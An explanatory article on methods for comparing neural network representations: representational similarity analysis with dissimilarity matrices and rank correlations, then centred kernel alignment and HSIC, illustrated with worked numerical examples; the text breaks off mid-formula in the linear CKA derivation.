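# Comparing neural network representations with dissimilarity matrices, Gaussian-kernel CKA and Procrustes distance

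## What is compared when two neural networks are compared from the inside?

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for every input. Two networks may start from different random weights, learn from different data or have different architectures. To find out whether they nevertheless learned the same thing, researchers can compare their outputs or their intermediate activations. Comparing activations helps researchers study how training proceeds, what extra width or depth adds to a network, and how closely an artificial network resembles a brain.

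*Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter by the neuroscientist Alex Williams, cites a review that found well over 30 measures in use for comparing networks' internal representations. Three of the best known are representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates tables of dissimilarities between inputs; centred kernel alignment (CKA), which aligns tables of similarities; and Procrustes distance, which rotates one network's activations onto the other's.

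All three methods start from the activations of a layer in each network. A researcher feeds n inputs through the first network, picks a layer with p units and writes its activations into a matrix X with n rows and p columns. Row i holds the layer's activations for input i, and column j holds the activations of unit j across all inputs. This matrix is the layer's representation of the inputs, and it can also be pictured as n points in p-dimensional space, one for each input. The second network, given the same inputs in the same order, yields a matrix Y that also has n rows but may have a different number of columns.

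For image networks, the researcher must also decide how to arrange the activations into rows. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters, or channels, at many positions in the image, so its activations for one image form a block instead of a row. The researcher can flatten the block into one long row, or give each position its own row and keep only the channels as columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, warns that after flattening, a measure that is unaffected by any reordering of columns will also be unaffected by scrambling the image's spatial layout.

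### Why units do not line up

Comparing X and Y column by column fails because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Swapping two units in one layer of a trained network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps two columns of X but doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 4,096 units has 4,096 factorial possible orderings, and nothing in training favours one over another.

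Two networks might learn the same units but in a different order. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Convergent Learning* with four networks of the same design, a variant of the early and influential image classifier AlexNet, trained on the ImageNet photographs from different random starts. The networks performed almost identically, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers took two networks at a time, correlated the activations of each unit in one with those of each unit in the other over the validation images, and looked for the pairing of units with the largest total correlation.

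Matching individual units worked for some and failed for others. When each first-layer unit was paired with its most correlated unit in the other network, and partners could be reused, the correlations ranged from near 1 down to about 0.3. Requiring every unit to have its own partner often made the poor matches much worse. Li and colleagues suggest this could happen if, for example, one network used six filters to cover the range of human faces and the other used five. Five of the six would then have a counterpart, and the sixth would be paired with a nearly unrelated unit. Using correlation does not seem to explain the poor matches, since a repeat with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence, kept seven of the eight best first-layer pairs.

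Researchers still match units when they want to align or combine the weights themselves. *Model Merging* (2026) describes two versions, one that pairs units by their activations over the data and one that pairs them by their weights and needs no data. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the weights. It gives each hidden unit a signature made of its incoming and outgoing weights, and reorders the units of every network to bring the signatures as close as possible to a common average. But reordering requires equal numbers of units, so a layer of 256 units can't be matched one-to-one with a layer of 1,024.

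### Comparing relations between inputs

Two networks have different units but receive the same inputs, so we can compare them using the rows of their matrices, one for each input. Any two inputs lie at some distance from each other in X and at some distance in Y, and each distance is a single number regardless of how many columns the matrix has. We can therefore check whether both networks put a cat close to a dog and far from a lorry without knowing how their units correspond.

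The idea is older than modern neural networks. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked in what sense a mental representation could resemble the thing it represents. They argued that the representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this correspondence between relations a second-order isomorphism, to distinguish it from a first-order resemblance between an object and its mental image. In 1998 Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on the same idea. In his theory, a visual system does not have to reconstruct the geometry of each shape, as long as it preserves the similarities among shapes. The strictest form of fidelity he described requires the representation to preserve the rank order of all the distances between shapes.

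Laakso and Cottrell (1998; journal version 2000), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, turned the idea into a measurement on artificial networks. Their motive was philosophical. Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts are positions in a network's space of activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could say when two such spaces were the same, because that would require matching their dimensions first. Laakso and Cottrell replied that two spaces can be compared without matching their dimensions, even if they have different numbers of dimensions. Their method computes the distances between the activations for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two lists of distances. The result stays the same if either space is shifted, rotated or reflected, because these changes preserve distances, or if it is uniformly rescaled, because that doesn't affect the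 correlation.

Laakso and Cottrell tested this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into five colour categories. In one experiment they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, and the networks with only one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the distances had an average correlation of 0.934 between networks. Their correlation with the distances between the raw inputs was only 0.232, so the networks had not simply copied a structure already in the data. The result was weaker when the input encoding differed. The correlation fell to about 0.3 between networks that received each sample's light spectrum and networks that received only a serial number. They attributed this drop to shorter training, but it still shows that networks can agree on the categories without agreeing on the distances.

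The matching problem is harder in neuroscience. A scanner measures voxels, small cubes of brain tissue that each contain a great many neurons, and no voxel corresponds to a particular unit in a computer model. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing tables of the dissimilarities between stimuli instead of comparing activity patterns directly. The same kind of table could be used for a brain region, a model, another person or another species. The paper named the method and used it to relate two visual areas of the human brain to a range of computational models. The method largely combined earlier ideas, and in the lecture *Introduction to representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte (2015) listed Edelman and Laakso and Cottrell among the forerunners.

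### Which differences should not count

Looking only at distances discards some information about the activations. Rotating all the points leaves every distance unchanged, so a method that uses only distances treats the rotated and original representations as identical. Such a method is invariant to rotation. More generally, a measure s(X, Y) is invariant to a type of change if applying that change to X or to Y never alters the score. Choosing invariances means deciding which differences between networks to treat as real, and Klabunde and colleagues arrange the usual invariances in a hierarchy.

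| Change to the representation | In symbols | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering of units | XP, with P a permutation matrix | unchanged | unchanged |
| Orthogonal transformation (rotation or reflection) | XQ, with QᵀQ = I | unchanged | unchanged |
| Isotropic scaling | aX, with a > 0 | all multiplied by a | unchanged |
| Translation | the same vector added to every row | unchanged | generally changed |
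| Invertible linear map | XA, with A any invertible matrix | generally changed | generally changed |

Reorderings are orthogonal transformations, and both orthogonal transformations and isotropic scalings are invertible linear maps. An invertible linear map can also stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another, as long as it does not collapse any direction to zero. Most measures first remove the effect of translation by subtracting the mean of each column.

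There is a good argument that a measure should ignore all invertible linear maps. The next layer of a network multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. If we replace X by XA and W by A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix, the product is still XW. The network's behaviour has not changed, so one might say that nothing of substance has changed. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued along these lines in 2017 for measures based on canonical correlation analysis, a classical statistical technique that is unaffected by invertible linear maps.

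*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that similarity measures invariant to invertible linear maps are unsuitable for wide layers. Suppose two representations X and Y both have n rows (one per input), p columns (one per unit) and rank n, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Any such measure s then gives s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every third representation Z, whatever the networks have learned.

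Since X has rank n, its rows are linearly independent, so we can add p − n rows to obtain a square invertible matrix X′. Adding rows to Y in the same way gives Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation give XA = Y. An invertible linear map therefore carries X exactly onto Y, and an invariant measure must give them the same score.

Two inputs and two units are enough to see it happen. Suppose one network represents the inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles and about 1.4 apart. Another represents them as (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which are almost the same point. The first network separates the inputs clearly and the second barely tells them apart, yet an invertible matrix turns one representation into the other. With as many dimensions as inputs, a linear map has enough freedom to send each input wherever it likes, and nothing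 about the arrangement survives. (Subtracting the column means removes one dimension, so for centred data the trouble begins at a width of n − 1.)

Real layers easily reach this width. The first layer in the networks of Li and colleagues has 96 channels at 55 × 55 positions, or 290,400 activations per image when flattened into a single row. A measure with the full invariance would need more than 290,400 images to detect any difference. Kornblith and colleagues note that some networks have layers with more neurons than there are examples in the training set.

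More data would solve that problem, at least in principle. It would not address the second objection from Kornblith and colleagues, which is that the scale of a direction affects how networks learn. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, first fits the directions along which the inputs vary most. Stretching a direction therefore changes what a network learns early and, if training stops early, can change what it ends up learning. Rotating the activations does not have this effect, because with the usual random initial weights the distribution of training paths stays the same. They also observe that networks from different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions that carry most of the variance). A measure that ignores scale scores two networks that agree only in these directions the same as two that agree only in the smallest ones.

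They recommend that a measure be invariant to orthogonal transformation and isotropic scaling, but nothing more. If it were also invariant to rescaling individual units, it would be invariant to every invertible linear map, because any such map breaks down into a rotation, a rescaling along the axes and another rotation.

There is still a case for the wider invariance, because a later layer can amplify a faint direction and use it. A researcher who asks what information a layer contains therefore has reason to ignore scale. According to *Mind over metrics*, a high score for predicting one system's activity from another's means that the second contains the information needed to reconstruct the first, whereas a high geometric score means that both organise that information in the same way. Invariance to rotation is not always wanted either. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations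 whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", where a rotation would destroy the meaning of the axes. But for hidden layers whose units have no agreed meaning, ignoring rotation seems reasonable. Li and colleagues found that groups of units in different networks often spanned the same small subspaces, even though the individual units within them differed.

### The same arrangement or the same outputs

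Everything so far concerns representational similarity, which is whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way at some layer. Functional similarity compares their outputs, for instance whether two classifiers assign the same label to each image. Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than either, since two networks can both be right 59% of the time but make their mistakes on different images.

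Klabunde and colleagues stress that neither kind of similarity guarantees the other, as the matrices above show. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the outputs identical but can greatly change the distances between inputs. Conversely, if X stays the same and W becomes −W, the representations at this layer are identical but every score the next layer computes from them has the opposite sign. In a less artificial case, two representations may differ only along a direction with very little variance. This hardly affects the distances, but the outputs can diverge if the next layer gives that direction a large weight.

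### Three networks on a line

An example with three networks illustrates the choice between measures. Each network has a layer with a single unit, and all three receive the same four inputs, so each representation consists of one position on a line for each input.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Network C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

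Network B has the first three inputs at the same positions as A and the fourth much further out. Network C uses the same four positions as A, but with inputs 1 and 2 swapped. None of the changes in the earlier table turns A into B or C. On a line, those changes can only shift, flip or rescale the whole set of points, which keeps the proportions between the gaps. The gaps between neighbouring inputs are 1, 2 and 4 in A, but 1, 2 and 17 in B. In C, the distance from input 2 to input 3 has grown from 2 to 3, while the distance from input 3 to input 4 is still 4.

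Either B or C could be considered more like A. B keeps the inputs in the same order as A, and a single cut along the line still separates input 1 from the rest. No single cut does so in C, where input 1 sits between inputs 2 and 3. However, the points in C have hardly moved from their positions in A. Inputs 1 and 2 have each shifted by one unit, while input 4 in B has shifted by 13. Any later layer that multiplies the activation by a fixed weight would therefore give nearly the same results for C as for A, but a very different result for B's fourth input.

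## How is a dissimilarity matrix built, and how are two of them correlated?

To decide with RSA whether network B or network C is closer to A, a researcher first computes a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs within each network. These values fill one table per network, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and the researcher then correlates the tables. Inputs 1 and 4 lie at positions 0 and 7 in network A, so their distance is 7. The full RDM of A is:

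| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Input 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal holds only zeros because every input is at distance zero from itself. The n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal therefore contain all the information, and the researcher copies them into a list in a fixed order. The diagonal stays out because its zeros agree in any two RDMs and would push the correlation up. For the three networks, the lists are:

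| Pair of inputs | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Network B | 1 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 19 | 17 |
| Network C | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The procedure is the same for real networks. In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) asked whether networks trained on images together with text or sound resemble the human hippocampus more than networks trained on images or text alone. They gave the image networks 50 photographs that five people had viewed in a brain scanner, and recorded the activations of the final pooling layer. The language models BERT and GPT-2 can't take images, so they received the words "a photo of" followed by the name of the object. Each network and brain region then had a 50 by 50 RDM with 1,225 distinct entries. As a group,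 the networks trained on several kinds of data matched the hippocampus better than the image-only and text-only groups, although differences between individual networks were not significant.

Choksi and colleagues used one minus the Pearson correlation as the dissimilarity, and compared the resulting representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) using Pearson correlation. Other measures can be used for either step, and they repeated the analysis with other dissimilarities to check that the trend held. The choice of inputs also matters, because an RDM contains no information about inputs outside the set, and a confounded set can make unrelated networks look alike.

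### Choosing the dissimilarity

Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the rows of X for inputs i and j, and let δ = xᵢ − xⱼ be the difference between them. The usual dissimilarities are:

| Dissimilarity | Formula | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √(δδᵀ) | rotation, reflection and translation of the representation |
| Squared Euclidean | δδᵀ | the same |
| Cosine | 1 − xᵢxⱼᵀ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖) | rotation and reflection; rescaling any input's row |
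| Correlation | 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation of xᵢ and xⱼ across units | reordering of units; rescaling any input's row, or adding a constant to it |
| Squared Mahalanobis (noise-normalised) | δΣ⁻¹δᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the noise | translation and any invertible linear map, provided Σ changes with it |
| Cross-validated | the average of δₐΣ⁻¹δᵦᵀ over pairs of different measurement runs a and b | the same as Mahalanobis |

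The Euclidean distance depends on the size of the activations as well as their pattern. Suppose three units respond to one input with (1, 2, 3) and to another with (10, 20, 30). The Euclidean distance between these responses is 33.7, but their cosine and correlation distances are zero because the second is a multiple of the first. If the second response is (11, 12, 13) instead, the correlation distance is still zero, while the cosine distance is 0.05.

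Whether to ignore response size depends on what it means in the network. If a layer responds to faint and bright versions of a picture with the same pattern at different strengths, correlation distance treats the two as identical. This is useful for studying what the picture shows, but it hides the layer's encoding of brightness. Correlation distance can also mislead when responses are weak. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that two stimuli which evoke only noise have a correlation near zero, so their correlation distance is about 1 even though nobody could use the responses to tell them apart.

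Correlation distance also lacks the invariance that Kornblith and colleagues recommended, since a rotation or reflection can change it. The responses (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a correlation of −1 and hence a distance of 2. Flipping the sign of the first unit for both inputs is a reflection, and it does not change their Euclidean or cosine distance. But the responses become (−1, 2, 3) and (−3, 2, 1), and the correlation distance drops to 0.09. This happens because the Pearson formula subtracts each row's mean across units, and that mean depends on which axes the units define. The correlation is also undefined for networks A, B and C, because each has only one unit and so has no variation across units.

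Cosine distance is safe under rotation but not under translation, so researchers who use it often subtract the column means first.

### When a few units are very large

Transformer language models often contain a few units with activations far larger than the rest. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum of one term per unit, so a unit with 100 times the standard deviation of an ordinary unit contributes on average 10,000 times as much. In a layer with 4,096 units, that single unit would account for about 71% of the average squared distance, and the RDM would mostly reflect differences in its activation.

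A large unit can also distort an RDM based on cosine similarity even if the unit never varies. Suppose it equals 1,000 for every input, while the other 4,095 units vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The large unit cancels out of every Euclidean distance. But all the activation vectors now point in nearly the same direction, so the typical cosine similarity between two inputs is 0.996 instead of about zero. Subtracting the column means removes this distortion, but not the distortion caused by a large unit that varies.

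When one large unit dominates the distances, the researcher can remove it or divide every unit by its standard deviation across the inputs. Dividing gives units that barely vary the same weight as the others, however, and makes the result depend on the choice of axes. Comparing the RDMs by rank doesn't remove the large unit's influence, because that unit has already determined the distances. Ranks do help when a single input is extreme, as input 4 is in network B.

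### Noise in brain measurements

The last two dissimilarities in the table come from neuroscience, where repeated measurements of the same stimulus differ. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the noise is large. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) found that dividing each measurement channel by the standard deviation of its noise was always better than no normalisation. Using the full noise covariance sometimes helped and never made it harder to tell models apart.

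Replacing the noise covariance with the covariance of the activations across inputs would be a mistake. In a layer with at least n − 1 units, this generally puts all n inputs at the same distance from one another, which erases the geometry. (If the covariance matrix has no inverse, this assumes the usual pseudo-inverse.) This is another instance of the problem that Kornblith and colleagues found with measures that are unchanged by every invertible linear map.

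Noise also makes distances too large. Even if two stimuli evoke the same true response, their measured responses will differ, and the squared distance between them will be above zero. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) shows that the expected squared distance equals the true one plus the variance of the noise in the measured difference, because squaring the difference multiplies the noise by itself. Cross-validation avoids this by multiplying the difference measured in one run by the difference measured in another, whose noise is independent. Its estimates are right on average, so some must be negative when the true distance is zero.

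If the excess is the same for every pair of stimuli, it does little harm, because adding a constant to all the distances doesn't change a Pearson or rank correlation. An uneven excess can favour one model over another. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated pure noise for four conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions. They compared the data with two models, one that grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and one that grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Neither model was true, but correlating ordinary RDMs favoured the first in 76.8% of the simulations. Cross-validated distances favoured each model equally often.

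However, cross-validation makes the estimates more variable. With two runs, the variance from noise alone doubles, though the increase shrinks as the number of runs grows. Both corrections matter when the comparison involves a brain, but comparing two trained networks requires neither, because a trained network normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same input.

### Comparing two lists of distances

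Schütt and colleagues set two minimum requirements for a measure that compares RDMs. It should reach its maximum when the RDMs are identical, and it should not depend on their overall scale, because units of distance in a network have no fixed relation to units in a brain or in another network. Cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and rank correlation all meet these requirements, but they differ in which other changes to an RDM leave the result unaffected.

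Cosine similarity divides the dot product of the two lists of distances by the product of their Euclidean norms. It measures distances relative to zero, so doubling every distance has no effect but adding 5 to every distance does. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean of each list first, so adding a constant has no effect either. Rank correlations depend only on the order of the distances in each list.

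The best known rank correlation is Spearman's rho. The researcher replaces each distance by its rank, from 1 for the smallest to m for the largest, where m is the number of distances, and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ gₖ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where gₖ is the difference between the two ranks of the k-th pair of inputs. For the six distances in the example, the ranks are:

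| Pair of inputs | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in A | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Rank in B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Rank in C | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The ranks in A and B are identical, so ρ = 1. Between A and C, four ranks differ by one, so the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. By this measure B is closer to A than C is, even though B's fourth input has moved much further than any input in C.

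Kendall's tau-a is also based on order. It takes every pair of distances, counts how many the two RDMs put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders and divides by the total. Six distances form 15 pairs. A and B agree on all of them, and A and C disagree on two, which gives (13 − 2)/15 = 0.733. The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
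| Cosine similarity | 0.961 | 0.983 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 0.886 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 1 | 0.733 |

Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation are higher for C than for B, though Pearson only barely. If we square the distances first, both are higher for B. Pearson is then 0.915 for B and 0.895 for C, and cosine is 0.959 for B and 0.952 for C. Rho and tau-a don't change, because squaring positive numbers preserves their order. Researchers must therefore report whether they squared the distances if they use Pearson or cosine, but not if they use a rank measure.

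The scores also have different baselines. An RDM in which all six distances are equal has no structure to share with A, but its cosine similarity with A is 0.876, so a cosine of 0.9 indicates much less similarity than it seems to. Pearson correlation is undefined for this RDM because its distances have no variance, and it averages about zero between RDMs with no systematic relation.

Cosine similarity can detect differences that Pearson correlation cannot. Diedrichsen and colleagues compared two models that had the same categories but different ratios of within-category to between-category distance. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean, which removes this difference, so it identified the right model only half the time. Cosine similarity on cross-validated distances could distinguish the two models.

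### Why ranks, and what they discard

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* why Kriegeskorte's group recommended ranks. An fMRI signal may reflect neural activity in a nonlinear way, so even a perfect model of the neurons may predict distances that aren't proportional to the measured ones. Unless researchers also trust their model of the measurement, they should expect the neural model to predict only the order of the distances. Researchers have continued to use Spearman's rho for this kind of comparison. For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used it to compare RDMs for 24 objects, built from EEG, fMRI and the layers of a convolutional network.

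The argument is weaker for two artificial networks. We can read their activations exactly, so nonlinear measurement is not a reason to compare only the order of their distances, though there may be other reasons. Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend comparing ranks when models predict only the order of the distances. When models predict ratios between distances, they recommend a more demanding comparison, because it makes it easier to tell good models from bad ones.

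Ranking the distances discards the sizes of the gaps between them. In the example, input 4 of network B could move from 20 to a million and ρ would remain 1. How much the distances can change without affecting ρ depends on the inputs. Suppose we add a fifth input at position 5.5 in all three networks. In A it is close to input 4 and far from input 1, but in B it is much closer to input 1 than to input 4. The order of the distances now differs, and ρ between A and B falls from 1 to 0.758, while ρ between A and C rises from 0.886 to 0.927. By this measure, C is now more similar to A than B is, because the new input lies in the gap that B stretched. With more inputs, the order of the distances generally constrains their sizes more tightly.

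### Tied distances

Neuroscientists often compare a brain with a categorical model, which predicts one small dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli within a category and one large dissimilarity for every pair across categories. Most entries in the model's dissimilarity matrix are therefore tied. Spearman's rho assigns tied values the average of the ranks they occupy, which gives the categorical model an unfair advantage.

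Suppose four stimuli form two categories of two, and the six measured distances have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with the two smallest falling within the categories. A categorical model gives these distances the ranks 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.5, and a more detailed model gives them the ranks 2, 1, 5, 3, 4 and 6. Both models rank the distances within categories below those between categories. Of the 15 pairs of distances, the detailed model orders 12 correctly and three wrongly, while the categorical model orders eight correctly and leaves the other seven tied.

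| Measure | Categorical model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.828 | 0.771 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| rho-a | 0.686 | 0.771 |

Rho favours the categorical model because its formula divides by the spread of the ranks, which ties reduce. Tau-a divides by the number of all pairs, so a tie earns nothing. The third measure, rho-a, is the average rho we would get by breaking the ties at random. Van den Bosch and colleagues give a formula that avoids the actual averaging:

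ρₐ = 12 Σ aₖbₖ / (m³ − m) − 3(m + 1)/(m − 1),

where aₖ and bₖ are the two ranks of the k-th distance.

The bias can change a study's result. Nili and colleagues simulated noisy brain data for 12 subjects and 92 images from a known geometry, then tested several models, including the true one. The true model scored significantly higher than all the others with tau-a, but two categorical models scored significantly higher than the true one with Spearman's rho. Nili and colleagues recommended tau-a for such comparisons despite its slowness, and Schütt and colleagues later recommended rho-a, which is faster. The choice between rho and rho-a matters mainly for hand-made models, because ties are rare when both RDMs come from real-valued activations, and without ties the two measures are equal.

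### Distances that share an input

Entries of an RDM that share an input are related, but all these measures treat them as separate pieces of evidence. For example, the distances from input 1 to input 2 and from input 1 to input 3 both depend on the response to input 1, so noise in that response affects both. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculated that, with independent noise of equal size and no true differences, two estimated distances have a correlation of 0.25 if they share an input and zero if they don't.

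These modest correlations add up. In a design with 40 conditions, the estimates vary 40 times as much in the direction where all distances rise or fall together as they do in most other directions. An ordinary cosine or Pearson correlation gives all directions equal weight, including the noisiest. The remedy is whitening, which gives less weight to directions where the noise is larger. If a and b are the two lists of distances and V is the covariance matrix of the errors, the whitened cosine similarity is

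aᵀV⁻¹b / √((aᵀV⁻¹a)(bᵀV⁻¹b)).

When V is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. Diedrichsen and colleagues tested the whitened version in simulations based on three fMRI experiments. Two were on finger movements, and the third used 92 images, with the layers of a neural network as the competing models. Whitening clearly increased the number of correct choices between models, often almost to the theoretical maximum for normally distributed data. Schütt and colleagues also found that whitening was better on average in simulations based on recordings from mice, but some brain areas were easier to identify without it.

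There is no statistical reason to whiten when comparing two trained networks without measurement noise. Whitening then only gives less weight to the overall level of the distances and more to how they differ. The whitened cosine is still relevant to comparing networks because it is identical to linear CKA when the whitening assumes independent, equal noise and the distances are ordinary squared Euclidean distances.

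### Weighting the features first

A researcher can also change the activations before computing any distances. For example, a layer might have two units. The first is 0 for animals and 1 for vehicles, and the second is 0 for small things and 1 for large things. The squared distance from a mouse to either an elephant or a bicycle is 1. If we double the first unit's activation, the squared distance from mouse to bicycle becomes 4, while the one from mouse to elephant remains 1. The layer still contains the same information, but its RDM now separates animals from vehicles more than it separates small things from large ones.

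Multiplying unit k by a weight wₖ multiplies its contribution to every squared Euclidean distance by wₖ². The new RDM is a sum of the individual units' RDMs, weighted by wₖ². Because these weights can't be negative, no weighting can make a unit reduce the distance between two inputs. If a researcher joins several layers into one long row, the squared Euclidean RDM of the combined row is likewise the sum of the layers' RDMs, so the layer with the largest or most numerous activations can dominate it. Correlation distances don't add in this way.

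Schütt and colleagues note that deep networks usually need such weights to match brain responses well. However, fitting the weights changes the hypothesis from whether the network arranges the inputs as the brain does to whether some set of weights would make it do so, which is easier to satisfy. With thousands of units, the weights may also fit chance features of the data, so the score must come from inputs or subjects not used in the fitting. When the split is by inputs, the score uses only distances between test inputs. With 40 of 50 inputs used for fitting and 10 for testing, each test uses just 45 of the 1,225 distances.

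## What does centred kernel alignment measure, and what does a Gaussian kernel change?

Spearman's rho put network B closer than network C to network A, because B keeps A's distances in the same order, but centred kernel alignment (CKA) puts C closer. Like RSA, CKA compares two n by n tables, one for each network. Its tables contain similarities between inputs instead of dissimilarities, and the sizes of the entries matter as well as their order.

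Kernel alignment comes from research on choosing kernels for learning algorithms. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh added centring in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), and in 2019 Kornblith and colleagues applied the centred version to comparing neural networks.

### From activations to a centred kernel matrix

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs from their activations. It must behave like a dot product, which means that we could assign each input a list of features, possibly an infinitely long one, so that k(x, x′) is the dot product of the two lists. The kernel matrix K holds k(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of inputs. With the linear kernel the features are the activations themselves, so K = XXᵀ. For network A, whose inputs lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7, each entry is the product of two positions:

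| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 7 | 21 | 49 |

These numbers depend on where zero happens to lie. Input 1 has no similarity to anything, including itself, only because it sits at the origin. Double centring removes this dependence. From each entry we subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole matrix. The entry for inputs 1 and 2 becomes 0 − 0 − 2.75 + 7.56 = 4.81. In matrix form the result is HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n and 1 is a column of n ones. For network A it is:

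| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 7.56 | 4.81 | −0.69 | −11.69 |
| Input 2 | 4.81 | 3.06 | −0.44 | −7.44 |
| Input 3 | −0.69 | −0.44 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| Input 4 | −11.69 | −7.44 | 1.06 | 18.06 |

Apart from rounding, every row and column now sums to zero. An entry is positive when two inputs lie on the same side of the average and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Cortes and colleagues show that double centring is equivalent to subtracting the average feature list from every input's list before taking dot products. For the linear kernel, we could instead subtract the column means of X, but when a kernel has infinitely many features, we can only centre the matrix.

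Skipping centring can distort the comparison. In an example from Cortes and colleagues, some points lie at −1 with the label −1 and the rest lie at 1 with the label +1. They compare the kernel xx′ + 1 with the label kernel yy′. The two differ only by the constant 1, which centring removes, so the centred alignment is 1 whatever the proportions of the two groups. The uncentred alignment is only 0.71 when the groups are equal in size. On a real data set called splice, the correlation between a kernel's alignment with the labels and its accuracy was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without.

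### HSIC and its normalisation

To compare two centred matrices, we multiply their matching entries and add up the products. Dividing the sum by (n − 1)² gives the plug-in estimate of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two variables are independent. With the linear kernel, it can detect only linear relations. With a Gaussian kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. An estimate from n samples has a bias of order 1/n, according to *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019), but a corrected estimator exists.

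HSIC alone is a poor measure of similarity because it grows with the activations. With the linear kernel, it is 784 between A and B, 85.6 between A and C, and 91.8 between A and itself. By this measure A would resemble B far more than it resembles itself, simply because B's fourth input lies so far out. CKA removes the scale by dividing by each network's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

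Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity of the two centred kernel matrices, read as long lists of numbers. It equals 1 when one centred matrix is a positive multiple of the other. Unlike a correlation between two RDMs, it can't be negative. This is because the kernels behave like dot products, so we can write the centred matrices as UUᵀ and VVᵀ, and the sum of the products of their matching entries equals the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV.

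The normalisation discards the scale of the activations. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) compared CKA with a related measure that keeps the scale, using several monkeys' brain regions together with computer models. CKA was worse at recovering the correct order of their pairwise relationships, which suggests that differences in scale between these systems carried useful information. But normalisation helped a great deal in the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues ran on trained networks, described below.

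### The linear form

With linear kernels, CKA has a simpler formula. Suppose we have already subtracted the column means from X and Y. The centred kernel matrices are then XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and the sum of the products of their entries is

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²,

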